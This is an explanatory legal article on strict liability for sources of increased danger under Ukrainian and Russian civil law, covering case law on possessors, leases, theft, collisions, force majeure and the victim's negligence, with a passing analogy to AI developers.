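# Strict liability for sources of increased danger and AI developers' spending on safety

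## What is a source of increased danger, and why is its possessor liable without fault?

In the civil law of Ukraine, Russia and several other countries, a source of increased danger (Ukrainian *dzherelo pidvyshchenoi nebezpeky*, Russian *istochnik povyshennoi opasnosti*) is an activity or object that creates a raised risk of harm to others. Cars, power lines and stores of explosives are standard examples. The possessor, meaning whoever lawfully holds the source, must pay for the harm it causes even after taking every proper care. The rule dates from the Soviet Russian civil code of 1922. The codes give only examples of dangerous things, so courts can extend the rule to things legislators never had in mind. Whether it could cover advanced AI, and whether AI developers would then spend more on safety, depends first on how it works for ordinary things like cars.

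### One accident under two rules

Suppose a woman has her car serviced on time and drives it through town below the speed limit. A brake line bursts because of corrosion that no normal inspection would have shown. The car runs through a crossing and breaks the leg of a pedestrian, who cannot work for three months.

Civil liability is the duty to compensate another person for a loss one has caused. It is separate from criminal punishment, so a pedestrian injured by a car can sue the driver for money even if nobody committed a crime. Under the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part Two*, compensation covers lost earnings, treatment, medicines and care, as well as "moral damage", meaning physical and mental suffering. If the driver does not have to pay, the pedestrian bears the loss, unless a third party is liable, such as the manufacturer of a defective car.

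The general rule is fault liability. Article 1064 of the Russian code requires a person who causes harm to compensate it in full, but releases anyone who proves that the harm was not their fault. Fault means either intent or less care than the law requires. Under this rule, our driver can clear herself with her service records, evidence of her speed and an expert on hidden corrosion, and the pedestrian gets nothing from her.

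Article 1166 of the Ukrainian code leads to the same result. *Засади цивільно-правової відповідальності у відносинах з джерелом підвищеної небезпеки*, a set of slides by Ukrainian Supreme Court judge Pohribnyi (Погрібний), gives the example of a car that hit a cow while a herdsman was grazing it. The lower courts ordered the cow's owner to pay simply because she owned it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Article 1166 requires fault and a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the damage, and the owner had proved that she was not at fault.

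A car, unlike a cow, falls under a special rule, set out in Article 1187 in Ukraine and Article 1079 in Russia. Under either article, our driver must pay unless she proves that the harm came from the pedestrian's own intent or from force majeure (an extraordinary event that could not be prevented in the circumstances, such as an earthquake). A burst brake line is neither, so the service records that would clear her under a fault-based rule do not help her here. This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the person liable was careless.

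Russian lawyers usually list four conditions of civil liability: unlawful conduct, harm, a causal link between them, and fault. The special rule removes fault, so a defendant can't avoid liability by proving that they took care. Under the general rule they can, and the burden of disproving fault is already theirs.

Ukraine's Supreme Court decided such a case on 9 August 2023. A parked car caught fire because of a technical malfunction, and the fire damaged the car beside it. The lower courts had rejected the neighbour's claim, partly because nobody had shown any fault. According to Pohribnyi's summary, the Supreme Court held that they had applied the wrong rule. The company that possessed the burning car was liable regardless of fault, and it had proved neither force majeure nor intent by the victim.

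### What the two codes list

*Harmful Damage of Enhanced Danger* (Ivanov, Kurilina and colleagues, 2018) gives the Ukrainian text in English. Under Article 1187(1), a source of increased danger is any activity connected with using, storing or maintaining vehicles, mechanisms and equipment. The article also covers using and storing chemical, radioactive, explosive, flammable and other substances, and keeping wild animals, service dogs and fighting dogs. The list ends in "etc." and is followed by a general condition that the activity must create an increased danger for the person carrying it on and for others.

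Article 1079(1) of the Russian code starts from legal entities and individuals whose activity involves increased danger to those around them. Its examples are vehicles, mechanisms, high-voltage electricity, nuclear energy, explosives and strong poisons, and then construction work. This list too ends in "etc.", and Bidyanova (Бидянова, 2023) describes it as merely illustrative. (The English translation of the code uses "source of special danger" for the same Russian term, and "owner" for the possessor.)

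The lists overlap heavily, but only the Ukrainian one includes animals and only the Russian one includes construction. Ukraine's text also expressly covers storage and maintenance, which helps explain why its Supreme Court had little difficulty with the case of a parked car. Scholars have also discussed at length a grammatical difference between the two texts. The Ukrainian paragraph equates the source with an activity, while the Russian paragraph uses separate phrases for the dangerous activity and the source that inflicts the harm, without defining how the two relate.

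The rules are similar in their general structure. Whoever lawfully holds the source, such as an owner or lessee, must pay compensation. If a thief takes the source, liability normally passes to the thief. A victim's gross negligence can reduce the compensation. When two sources collide, such as two cars, the ordinary fault rule applies to the possessors' claims against each other.

### The test of incomplete control

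Russia's Supreme Court gave a test for what else belongs on the open list in point 18 of Plenum Resolution No. 1 of 26 January 2010, which guides lower courts on harm to life and health. Ogorodnikova (Огородникова, 2022) reproduces the definition closely in *Особенности гражданско-правовой ответственности владельца источника повышенной опасности*, a survey in a student journal. A source of increased danger is any activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. The definition also covers the use, transport and storage of objects and substances with the same properties.

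The formula predates both current codes. Ogorodnikova traces it to a resolution of the Supreme Court of the USSR of 5 September 1986. Ukraine's Supreme Court used almost the same words in guidance of 27 March 1992, and another high court there repeated the test in 2013. Courts in the two countries have therefore used the same Soviet definition, though their lists differ.

Under the definition, a source of increased danger must make harm more likely than in ordinary life because humans cannot fully control it. A kitchen knife can kill, but the person holding it largely controls what it does. The driver of a speeding lorry can steer it, but its mass and momentum prevent him from stopping it at once if a tyre bursts. Ivanov and colleagues mention speed, temperature, weight and energy as properties that nobody can fully control with present technology, and that make harm more likely even when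 everyone follows the safety rules.

*Statement of Increased Danger in Medicine* (Buletsa, 2013) lists X-ray equipment, lasers and strong drugs among the sources of increased danger but excludes surgery itself. An operation can be dangerous, but the surgeon controls the instruments, and a danger under control does not meet the test. Some readers may find this unconvincing, since patients bleed and react to anaesthetics in ways that surgeons cannot control.

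The harm must also come from the property that makes the source dangerous. Under the Ukrainian guidance, the special rule applies if a stationary car rolls away by itself and hits someone, even though nobody was using it. If a passenger in a stationary car opens the door into a passer-by, the general fault rule applies, because the car's weight and fuel played no part in the injury.

*On the Concept and Attributes of a Source of Increased Danger* (2026), a Russian article, rejects the idea that a source must be beyond human control. It would instead require that the activity be lawful, have an increased potential for harm and have an insufficiently predictable outcome. The proposal has some merit. People have only partial control over almost everything they own, so a court applying the 2010 definition always has to decide how much control is enough. But predictability is also a matter of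 degree, so a court would still have to decide how unpredictable an outcome must be.

### An activity or an object?

Soviet jurists argued for decades over what a source of increased danger is. Mikhail Agarkov, Boris Antimonov and Olimpiad Ioffe held that it is an activity. Antimonov wrote in 1952 that the source is always an action or a system of actions, never a "thing". On this view, the danger comes from driving a car, fueling it or leaving it on a slope, not from the car itself.

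Ekaterina Fleishits took the opposing view in 1951. Buletsa quotes her as locating the danger in the properties of things, or forces of nature, that people cannot fully control at the current level of technology. On this view, dynamite is dangerous because of its properties, even while it is stored in a shed. T. B. Maltsman and Anatoly Sobchak also held this view.

The theory that the source is an object and the theory that it is an activity are closer than they sound. Ogorodnikova notes that the object theorists never considered objects apart from human activity, and that they listed storage, operation and transport as the ways the danger arises. If storing dynamite counts as an activity, both theories make the owner of the shed liable. Some writers are hard to place in either camp. Buletsa counts O. A. Krasavchikov among those who saw the source as an activity, but his best-known contribution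 classifies sources as physical, chemical, physico-chemical or biological, largely by the properties of things such as blast furnaces, poisons, reactors and microbes.

Present law has not settled whether the source is an object or an activity. The first paragraph of Article 1187 of the Ukrainian code defines it as an activity, but the second refers to a vehicle, mechanism or "other object" whose use, storage or maintenance creates the danger. Ogorodnikova reads Russian law as following the activity theory, but also reports V. M. Boldinov's view that one of the code's two phrases means a process and the other the object used in it. *Источник повышенной опасности*, a Russian article on the physical and legal features of such sources, argues that courts cannot classify cases consistently because Article 1079 leaves open the choice between object, activity and some combination. The 2026 article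 would recognise both dangerous objects and dangerous activities.

Two Ukrainian decisions in Pohribnyi's slides show judges drawing on both theories. In the case of the burning car, the court focused on the object. It reasoned that a car counts as a source of increased danger because of its construction, including its fuel and electrical systems, rather than its ability to move, and that its harmful properties had shown themselves and caused damage. In another case, a basketball stand collapsed and injured a child, and the court stressed that Article 1187 concerns an activity, not an object. It held that a dangerous activity must be constant and cannot consist of a single untypical use of something otherwise harmless. Parental supervision, proper use and proper maintenance would have prevented the injury, so the stand was within reasonable human control and was not a source of increased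 danger.

In both cases the court could probably have reached the same result in the other theory's terms. The choice of theory would matter more for something without a physical body, because the object theorists had material things in mind, which the activity theory did not require.

### The history of the rule and the reasons for it

The term first appeared in Russian legislation in the civil code of 1922. According to Ogorodnikova, that code imposed the liability on persons and enterprises whose activity was dangerous to those around them, such as railways, trams and dealers in flammable materials. Most of the defendants would have been enterprises. The Soviet republics kept the rule in their codes of the 1960s, including Ukraine's of 1963 and Russia's of 1964, and it passed from them into the codes now in force. By then the typical defendant had changed, and many cases concerned private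 cars.

Lawyers usually defend the rule with some combination of four reasons. The most basic is that the possessor creates the risk. In a judgment of 21 April 2021 about a driver who hit a pedestrian, Ukraine's Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who starts to operate a car takes on all the risks of doing so, including the risk of harming someone without being at fault. The pedestrian has imposed no comparable risk on the driver. This reason also explains the exception for collisions between two cars, where liability depends on fault because each driver has exposed the other to the same kind of danger.

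The possessor also benefits from the source of danger. A haulage firm makes money from its lorries, and if strangers had to pay for accidents that were not the firm's fault, they would in effect be subsidising it. The argument is stronger for the railways of 1922 than for a retired couple with a small car, whose only benefit from driving is convenience.

A third reason is that the possessor can spread the cost. A broken leg may ruin one pedestrian, whereas a pool of motorists can pay for it through slightly higher premiums. Ukrainian law prohibits driving without liability insurance, and Ivanov and colleagues list other policies that were compulsory as of 2018, including cover for high-danger industrial sites and for owners of certain dog breeds. The Supreme Court confirmed in April 2022 that the insurer must pay for blameless accidents too. However, insurance does not cap what the possessor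 owes. Under Article 1072 of the Russian code, an insured person whose policy does not cover all the harm must pay the difference.

The remaining reason for holding the possessor liable is that the possessor controls the source. This seems to conflict with the definition, under which a source of increased danger is something that people cannot fully control. The Soviet jurists V. T. Smirnov and Anatoly Sobchak, whose argument Buletsa reports, answered this objection by separating freak accidents from statistical ones. A freak accident comes from a coincidence that will not recur, so nobody can plan for it. Nobody could have prevented a statistical accident on the day, but such accidents recur at a rate that people can foresee and reduce. Our driver could not have known that her brake line would burst that morning, but the owner of ten thousand cars knows that some brake lines will burst every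 year and can have fewer of them burst by replacing the lines sooner. Smirnov and Sobchak argued that liability for statistical accidents pushes the person who caused the harm, and everyone else in the same business, to take more than the usual precautions.

*Розподіл ризику завдання шкоди в деліктних зобов'язаннях з позицій економічного аналізу права*, a Ukrainian article on the economics of civil liability, also defends placing the risk on a blameless possessor as both fair and cost-effective. Whether the rule is fair to the pedestrian does not depend on how possessors respond to it, but its effect on precautions does. A possessor who must pay for accidents whether or not they were careful has a reason to take more care only if the extra care costs less than the accidents it prevents.

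## Who counts as the possessor?

Strict liability can encourage precautions only in the person who has to pay. That person is obvious when owners drive their own cars, but one company may own a lorry while another hires it and a third employs the driver, and relatives often lend each other cars without signing anything. To decide who is liable, Ukrainian and Russian courts ask who had a lawful basis for holding the source of danger and who actually controlled it.

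### Lawful basis and actual control

Article 1079(1) of the Russian code gives ownership, a lease, a power of attorney and an official order as examples of a lawful basis. A power of attorney is a document in which the owner authorises someone else to drive their car. An official order is a public body's decision to hand the source over to someone. Article 1187(2) of the Ukrainian code also gives examples, namely ownership, other property rights, contracts and leases.

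Russia's Supreme Court (Верховный Суд РФ, 2024) added actual control to the test in a case about a father and son. The father had given his son a one-year power of attorney to drive his car. In June 2022 the son, who had no liability insurance, caused a crash that did 185,561 roubles of damage to another car. He accepted the claim in full, but the lower courts ordered the father to pay, reasoning that a power of attorney without insurance did not transfer possession. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that the person liable is whoever had civil-law authority to use the source, actually possessed it and was using it when the harm occurred. The power of attorney gave the son that authority, and he was driving. The lack of insurance could only serve as evidence if someone disputed the transfer.

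"Lawful" here refers to the right to hold the car, so a borrower who speeds through a red light is still a lawful possessor.

The requirement of use at the moment of harm suits moving cars better than stored objects. In the Ukrainian case of August 2023, the car that caught fire was parked. The neighbour sued both an individual and the company that held the car. According to Pohribnyi, the Supreme Court rejected the claim against the individual because the duty falls on the possessor, not on whoever directly caused the damage. A company that keeps explosives in a warehouse would presumably be liable in the same way.

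### Owners and spouses

An owner who drives meets both parts of the test, but it is not always clear who the owner is. In March 2021 a man in Vladivostok crashed a Toyota into a company's Lexus. The Toyota was registered in his wife's name, and the lower courts ordered her to pay 1,893,300 roubles. The Supreme Court overturned the rulings in January 2025. Registering a car with the traffic police does not determine who owns it. Property acquired during marriage normally belongs to both spouses, so either may lawfully possess it. The lower courts had to reconsider who possessed the Toyota.

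### Employees and contractors

An employee who drives the employer's lorry has physical control of it but is not its possessor. The Grand Chamber of Ukraine's Supreme Court confirmed this on 5 December 2018, in a case included in the court's digest of insurance disputes. An insurer had sued both a company and the driver who caused a crash in the company's vehicle. The Grand Chamber held that the driver was the wrong defendant because he had been doing his job and the employer was the lawful possessor.

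The employer's liability covers the tasks in the employment contract, other work that the employer assigns, and work that circumstances require, on or off the premises. An employee is liable to the victim as possessor only if they took the vehicle unlawfully, for instance for a private trip without permission. In September 2018 the Supreme Court held Tegola-Ukraina liable for a crash that its employee had caused, although no insurer covered the driver's liability.

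Self-employed drivers are a harder case. In May 2019 Ukraine's Supreme Court held that an owner did not have to pay for a crash by a driver working under a civil-law contract, because the two had no employment relationship. Yet the Tegola-Ukraina ruling mentioned a contract for work alongside an employment contract, as if both had the same effect. Russian law is clearer, because its statute on compulsory motor insurance does not treat someone who drives for the owner under either an employment or a civil-law contract as a possessor. If Ukrainian courts followed the 2019 decision strictly, a haulage firm could avoid liability by making its drivers contractors.

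### Leases with and without a crew

Under a lease, possession depends on who supplies the operator. In March 2024 a backhoe loader on a Moscow building site ran over nearly 2.9 kilometres of aluminium profile belonging to GrandTorg. The building firm MSU-1 had hired the machine from Gorodok, whose staff operated it. GrandTorg sued MSU-1 for about 698,000 roubles. According to a Supreme Court order of July 2026, the lower courts classified the contract as a lease, concluded that MSU-1 was the possessor and ordered it to pay.

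The legal news agency RAPSI reported in September 2026 that the Supreme Court had overturned those decisions. In a lease with a crew, the lessor provides both the vehicle and the people who run it. The vehicle therefore stays in the lessor's possession, and under Article 640 of the Russian code the lessor pays for harm to third parties. It can recover the money from the lessee by proving that the lessee was at fault. The court told the judges rehearing the case to establish who was controlling the loader and on what basis. A similar question arises when customers use an AI model that runs on its developer's computers.

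Article 648 makes the lessee liable if the lessee supplies the driver, as in ordinary car hire and car sharing. A lessee who lends the car to someone else may still be liable. In Tyumen, a car-sharing customer broke the rental contract by letting an acquaintance drive, and had to pay more than 1.2 million roubles after a crash, according to Вслух.ru's *Арендатор каршеринга в Тюмени обязан возместить более 1,2 млн рублей за ДТП*.

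### The friend who borrows the car

Russian courts have reached conflicting decisions about cars lent informally. In 2015 a man named Borisov fatally injured a pedestrian while driving a car owned by a woman named Klepikova. Klepikova had given him the keys and registration papers but no power of attorney, and the insurance policy named him as a driver. The pedestrian's family sued Klepikova for medical and funeral costs and for moral damage. An appeal court found her liable because the loan lacked proper paperwork.

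The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2017. It reasoned that the list of lawful bases for possession was not exhaustive, and that drivers had not needed to carry a power of attorney since November 2012. Borisov was therefore the lawful possessor. The family had refused to replace Klepikova with Borisov as the defendant, so they lost the case entirely.

A ruling that RAPSI reported in August 2026 supports the opposite view. A man driving a vehicle he did not own wrecked a woman's car. The insurer paid her 400,000 roubles, and the lower courts ordered the driver to pay the remaining amount, about 1.5 million, but rejected her claim against the vehicle's owner. The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that handing over keys and registration papers shows only that the owner allowed someone else to use the vehicle. The owner remains the possessor unless she proves that she transferred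 possession in the way the law requires.

The insurance policy that named Borisov could reconcile the two rulings, but the 2017 court also relied on the keys and papers, which the 2026 court considered insufficient. An owner in Russia who lends a car would now be wise to sign a power of attorney.

Ukrainian courts seem readier to accept an informal handover. In one case, a car owner let someone else drive and died in the crash as a passenger. The lower courts rejected his widow's claim against the insurer. They reasoned that he was still responsible for the car because he had not formally transferred it, so he could not also be a victim. Ukrainian Judiciary's *The owner of an insured car, who lawfully transferred control of it* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court overturned this in August 2024. Ukraine's motor insurance law treats possession of an insured car as lawful unless a law or court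 decision provides otherwise. Nobody had shown that the driver held the car unlawfully, so the driver was the insured person and the owner was a victim. This presumption comes from insurance law, so it might not decide a pedestrian's claim against a surviving owner.

In another Ukrainian case, neither driver owned the car he was driving. SUD.UA's *The driver was not the owner of the car* (2026) describes a collision in March 2014 in which a teenager, driving with his father's permission, injured the driver of a borrowed car. The teenager argued that he had not been a lawful possessor and that the other driver could not claim for damage to someone else's car. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that a driving licence and the registration certificate were enough to make the injured man a lawful user, so he could claim for the damage to the car. The teenager had to pay himself,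 because Ukrainian law makes minors aged 14 to 18 liable for the harm they cause.

Control can matter even between two people on the same vehicle. Two girls were riding an electric scooter when it hit a pedestrian in Poltava. The appeal court there held in November 2025 that only the girl who was steering had been in control, according to the Ukrainian bar association's digest of e-scooter cases. She was under 14, so her mother, not the passenger's, had to pay.

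### Documents that do not match the facts

The Russian rulings on the excavator and the married couple show that a document's title does not decide who has possession. By the same reasoning, an owner who signs a lease but keeps operating the equipment should remain liable. But a genuine lease transfers the risk, even to a company with few assets.

In Russia the owner has to prove the transfer. This helps victims, who can look up a car's registered owner but rarely know what the owner agreed with the driver. If nobody can establish who was in control, the owner therefore pays by default, unless the owner can show that someone took the source unlawfully.

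### Theft and careless owners

A thief would escape liability under the usual test because he has control without any lawful basis, so both codes have a separate rule for theft. Under Article 1079(2) of the Russian code, possessors are not liable if they prove that someone took the source from them unlawfully, and the thief is liable instead. If the possessor was at fault for the theft, typically by leaving the keys in an unlocked car, the court may hold both of them liable.

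Ukraine's Supreme Court applied the same approach on 20 September 2023. It held that an owner whose carelessness in handling or storing a car let someone else take it must share the duty to compensate with the person who caused the crash. The liability is otherwise strict, but here it depends on the owner's fault. Owners have a complete defence only if they were careful, which gives them a reason to lock up dangerous things.

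The same court was more lenient in August 2020, when it held that willingly handing a car to a drunk driver did not make the owner liable for the harm that followed. The result is consistent in terms of possession, because this owner had transferred the car voluntarily, while the thief had not received it from anyone. But it makes little sense as a way of preventing accidents, since giving a car to someone who is visibly drunk is surely more dangerous than forgetting to lock it.

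### When two sources collide

Suppose Anna and Boris are each driving their own car when the cars collide. The damage to Anna's car comes to 100,000 roubles, and her passenger's injuries come to 200,000. A court finds Anna 30 per cent at fault and Boris 70 per cent.

The ordinary fault rule applies between the two possessors under Article 1079(3) of the Russian code and Article 1188(1) of the Ukrainian code. Boris owes Anna 70,000 roubles for her car. He would owe the full 100,000 if only he had been at fault, and nothing if only Anna had been. Ukraine's Supreme Court confirmed in August 2019 that neither possessor can claim from the other if neither is at fault.

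In Russia, both possessors are jointly and severally liable to a third person, so the passenger can demand the whole 200,000 from either driver, even one who was not at fault. If Anna pays everything, she can then recover 140,000 from Boris.

Ukraine's Article 1188(2) also makes those who jointly caused harm to a third person pay regardless of fault, but the Supreme Court has read "jointly" narrowly. In a March 2023 case, a child steering an electric scooter collided with a lorry, and another child died. The court held that possessors cause harm jointly only if each of them behaved unlawfully, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The lorry driver had obeyed the rules, so the claimant should have sued the parents of the child who was steering, not the road company that possessed the lorry.

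This reading largely restores the fault requirement for claims by third persons. A pedestrian hit by a lorry can claim from its possessor even if the driver did everything right, but a victim of a collision between the same lorry and a scooter cannot. The reading also left the bereaved family to sue another child's parents, who probably had less money than a road company.

Because the collision rule is less generous, courts must decide whether two sources were involved. A Moscow driver whose car had broken down got out to put a warning sign on the road, and a passing car killed him. His widow, Tatyana Popova, sued the other driver, according to the Russian Supreme Court's notice of 13 October 2026. Three courts treated the accident as an interaction between two sources and rejected the claim because the other driver was not at fault. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the Supreme Court disagreed,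 holding that a car with a dead engine is not a source of increased danger and that a driver who has left it is a pedestrian. The other driver therefore could not escape liability by showing a lack of fault.

The result seems right, since the stalled car did not cause its driver's injury, but the reasoning is broader than the case needed. A car with a dead engine can still catch fire or roll downhill, and Ukrainian courts would apply strict liability in both cases.

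### Recovering the money from someone else

A possessor who has compensated the victim may have a claim, called recourse, against the person who caused the accident. Article 1191 of the Ukrainian code and Article 1081 of the Russian code generally allow the payer to recover what they paid. A possessor can seek recourse against a thief or a careless employee, for example, but bears the loss if that person has no money.

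Courts may also reduce the amount an employer recovers from its employee. Ukraine's state-owned Oschadbank compensated the owners of cars that its employee had damaged in a crash while on duty, then sued the employee. In January 2023 the Supreme Court accepted the bank's right to recourse but upheld a 50 per cent reduction, because of the employee's finances and because the offence was negligent, not deliberate. The bank therefore bore half of the compensation, although it had not caused the crash itself.

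Neither recourse article mentions manufacturers, but both are broad enough to cover a manufacturer that caused the harm. The driver in the first section, whose brake line burst, must compensate the pedestrian first. She can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by proving that a manufacturing defect caused the failure. If the line had corroded after ten winters on salted roads, she would probably fail. The pedestrian may also be able to sue the manufacturer directly, since Article 1095 of the Russian code imposes strict liability for defective goods. That article applies only to goods bought for consumer use, so it would not cover a haulage firm's lorry.

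The possessor thus bears the loss if nobody can prove the defect or if the manufacturer has gone out of business. In those cases, the company that designed the dangerous product does not pay for the accident.

| Situation | Who pays the victim |
|---|---|
| The owner drives | The owner |
| An employee drives on duty | The employer |
| A self-employed driver works for the owner | The owner in Russia; unsettled in Ukraine |
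| A lessor provides the vehicle and its crew (Russia) | The lessor |
| A lessee provides the driver (Russia) | The lessee |
| A friend borrows the car with a power of attorney | The friend |
| A friend borrows the car with only the keys and papers | In Russia, the owner, unless the owner proves that possession passed; in Ukraine, probably the friend |
| A thief takes the car from a careful owner | The thief |
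| A thief takes the car because the owner was careless | The thief and the owner |
| Two sources collide and injure a third person | In Russia, both possessors; in Ukraine, only those who behaved unlawfully |
| Two sources collide and damage each other | Each possessor, according to their share of fault |

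## What defences does the possessor have, and what must the victim prove?

Since proof of care is no defence, the victim only has to prove the harm and its cause. Three things can release the possessor from liability completely: force majeure, the victim's own intent, or someone's unlawful seizure of the source.

### Proving harm and its cause

Victims prove harm mostly with documents. After a collision between a car and an electric scooter, a trial court rejected the car owner's claim because the repair order did not seem to match the damage in the police record. According to the Ukrainian bar association's digest of e-scooter cases, the Kyiv Court of Appeal reversed that decision in October 2025. Both documents mentioned the mirror on the driver's door and the paint on the front left door, and the defendant had never disputed the cost.

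Causation is harder. Bohdan Karnaukh (2024), in *Причинний зв'язок у деліктному праві*, a Ukrainian doctoral thesis on causation in civil liability, notes that Ukraine's civil code never uses the term "causal link" and gives no rules for establishing one. Karnaukh proposes that a court first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. It should then ask whether the connection is strong enough to justify liability, and limit liability to the kind of harm whose risk made the conduct wrongful.

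The case of the car door opened into a passer-by passes the first step, because the injury would not have happened without the car, but it fails the second because doors are not what makes cars dangerous. The claim against the passenger's mother in the Poltava scooter case failed at the first step.

Ukraine's Supreme Court makes liability depend on unlawful conduct as well as harm and causation, even for sources of increased danger. This condition seems odd when a driver has broken no rule, but it seldom burdens the victim because the defendant has to disprove unlawfulness, as Supreme Court judge Vasyl Krat (2023) explains in *Практика Верховного Суду у справах про компенсацію моральної шкоди*. Karnaukh would drop the condition where liability rests on danger, and require only a dangerous activity, harm and a causal link between them.

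Some victims can't trace their own injury to its cause. Suppose a disease strikes 10 in every 10,000 people in a region, but 25 in every 10,000 among people living near a chemical works. The works probably caused 15 of those 25 cases, or 60 per cent, but nobody can tell which ones. Karnaukh would treat causation as proved for every exposed victim when exposure more than doubles the risk, as it does here, because each case is then more likely than not to come from the exposure.

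If the rate near the works were 15 in 10,000, only a third of the cases would be due to the works, so every claim would fail. The works would pay nothing for the five illnesses it had caused. Karnaukh proposes proportional liability, under which all 15 patients would recover a third of their losses and the works would pay for about as much harm as it does. He would confine this to cases where ordinary proof is impossible and the statistics are reliable.

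In November 2022 Ukraine's Supreme Court eased the burden of proof for patients who sue over their treatment. It held that they need only point to a violation, which the hospital or doctor must then answer, because patients cannot be expected to have medical knowledge. The same reasoning would fit a claim about complicated machinery, but the ruling covers only medical services.

### Force majeure and defects inside the source

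Under the Russian code, force majeure must be both extraordinary and unpreventable. The Ukrainian code's wording is "extraordinary *or* unpreventable", which, read literally, would excuse the driver whose brake line burst from hidden corrosion. Ukrainian courts do not read it literally. In the case of the parked car that caught fire, the company could not rely on the fault in the car's electrical or fuel system as a defence.

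A hidden defect does not count as force majeure, because force majeure has to come from outside the dangerous activity. Brakes fail, wires short-circuit and tanks corrode, and these failures are a large part of what makes the source dangerous. If a hidden defect were a defence, victims would lose their claims in just the cases where strict liability protects them and the fault rule does not.

Ordinary traffic accidents do not qualify as force majeure either. In the case of the scooter and the lorry, the trial court rejected the claim against the road company partly on that ground. Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld the result but said that this ground was wrong.

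Businesses often write their own lists of force majeure events into contracts, which can include strikes or supplier failures. Such clauses do not bind a pedestrian who never signed the contract. The Supreme Court treats this kind of force majeure as traditionally a contractual matter, according to Ukrainian Judiciary's *SC Civil Cassation Court clarifies the conditions under which force majeure affects* (2024). For people outside the contract, the Ukrainian code uses a different term, *nepereborna syla* or "insurmountable force", but English translations tend to use "force majeure" for both.

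### The victim's intent

A possessor does not have to compensate someone who meant to be harmed. The usual example is a person who jumps in front of a train to commit suicide. The victim's carelessness, however extreme, does not release the possessor from liability. Pohribnyi cites a December 2023 ruling by Ukraine's Supreme Court on the death of a severely drunk person whose careless actions had caused the accident. The court held that the possessor was still liable, because only force majeure or the victim's intent would have prevented liability.

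A Russian case is less clear-cut. A drunk woman in the Irkutsk region laid her head on a railway track, and the driver of a freight train could not stop in time. The court ordered the state railway company to pay compensation for physical and moral suffering, according to rusbankrot.ru's *The court obligated Russian Railways to pay 50 thousand rubles*. For this defence, the victim must have intended the harm and not just the act that led to it. The woman meant to lay her head on the rail, but she may have been too drunk to understand what would follow, and the railway had to prove that she did understand.

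### Unlawful seizure

The rule on stolen cars, which Russia's Supreme Court restated in January 2025 in the case of the married couple's Toyota, also applies to other sources of increased danger. It is the only complete defence in which the possessor's care matters. Having guarded its explosives well helps a mining company in court if a thief sets them off, but careful handling doesn't help if they go off by accident.

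### Would a cyberattack be a defence?

Suppose an outsider breaks into a port crane's control system and drops a container on another company's worker. The port could argue that this was a seizure, since the intruder, like a car thief, controlled the crane without legal authority.

The victim could answer that the crane never left the port's possession, because it stood where it always had and the port's staff could have cut the power. Both the port's argument and the victim's are reasonable. The wording of the Russian code slightly favours the victim because it refers to the source leaving the possessor's hold. The Ukrainian code refers to a person who unlawfully takes hold of an object, which is a little more favourable to the port.

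Even if a court accepted that the intruder had seized the crane, the port would have to show that its security was sound. A default password looks very much like a key left in an unlocked car, so the port would probably share the liability with the intruder. In practice the port might pay all the damages, since victims can rarely find the intruder.

Many attacks don't involve taking control. If malicious software only disables the cooling at a chemical plant, for example, the plant's possessor has to argue force majeure. Ukraine's law on chambers of commerce gives that argument some support, because it lists "unlawful acts of third parties" among force majeure events. However, the list mainly concerns people who cannot perform their obligations, usually under a contract.

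Russian guidance from March 2016, also written for breaches of obligations, treats an event as unpreventable if nobody in the same line of business could have avoided it or its consequences. Few cyberattacks would meet this test, because companies face them all the time and many exploit weaknesses that other companies have already fixed. An attack by a foreign intelligence service using a new method would be more likely to meet it.

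The plant also does not escape liability simply because a criminal's act came between its activity and the harm. Karnaukh argues that a third person's deliberate act does not in itself break the causal chain. Courts should look at all the circumstances, and for online platforms Karnaukh gives most weight to how much control the operator had over its users' actions. On that approach, a plant that could have isolated its cooling system from the internet would usually remain liable.

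The defence that a source was stolen from its possessor is hard to apply to software, because a thief who copies a program leaves the original with the possessor. A court could treat the copy as a separate source with the thief as its possessor, or it could hold that the defence was not meant for things that can be copied.

### Reductions for the victim's gross negligence

Under Article 1083 of the Civil Code of the Russian Federation and Article 1193 of the Ukrainian code, the victim's gross negligence reduces the compensation if it helped to cause the harm or made it worse. Ordinary inattention, such as a pedestrian misjudging the speed of a car, has no effect. A pedestrian who lies down drunk on an unlit road is grossly negligent. In cases between these two, courts have to consider the setting and the victim's condition.

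The size of the reduction should depend on each side's degree of fault. But Krysov (Крысов, 2023), in *О равной вине должника и кредитора при применении статей 404, 1083*, observes that when both are to blame, Russian courts usually assume, without saying so, that the two sides are equally at fault.

Victims get more protection for personal injury than for property damage. If the victim was grossly negligent and the possessor was blameless, a Russian court may refuse all compensation for damaged property, but it cannot do so for death or injury. Under both codes, the victim's fault also does not reduce awards for the extra costs of an injury, such as treatment and care, for the support of a dead victim's dependants, or for funeral costs.

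Suppose the drunk man on the unlit road loses 300,000 roubles in earnings and a laptop worth 50,000, and needs treatment costing 200,000. The driver was not at fault, and the court halves the damages wherever the law allows. The man gets 150,000 for his earnings and the full 200,000 for his treatment. He may get 25,000 or nothing for the laptop.

So proof of care is no defence, but it can still help the possessor. When the victim was grossly negligent, it can reduce the damages, and in Russia it can eliminate damages for property. It makes no difference if the victim behaved sensibly.

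### Reductions for a defendant of limited means

A court may also reduce what a natural person must pay in view of their finances. Russian law does not allow this reduction if the defendant caused the harm intentionally, and Ukrainian law does not allow it if a crime caused the harm. *Application by the Court of the Norm of Clause 3, Article 1083* (2026), in the journal *Russian Judge*, describes the reduction as an exception to the general rule of fully restoring the victim's position. Courts should establish the defendant's circumstances and income, compare them with the victim's, and ask whether the defendant acted in good faith.

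Companies cannot have the compensation they owe reduced because they are short of money. A pensioner who causes a crash may be able to pay less because of a small pension, but a haulage firm in financial difficulty owes the full amount.

### Which losses the possessor must cover

Article 22 of the Ukrainian code defines losses as both the damage to property and the income that the owner would ordinarily have earned. It requires full compensation unless a law or contract sets a higher or lower amount. If the owner has already repaired the property, the court bases the award on the actual cost of materials and labour. Otherwise, it uses the cost of the repairs still needed. In March 2026 a court in Zaporizhzhia used this method when it ordered an electric scooter rider to reimburse an insurer 58,464 hryvnias for repairs to a car.

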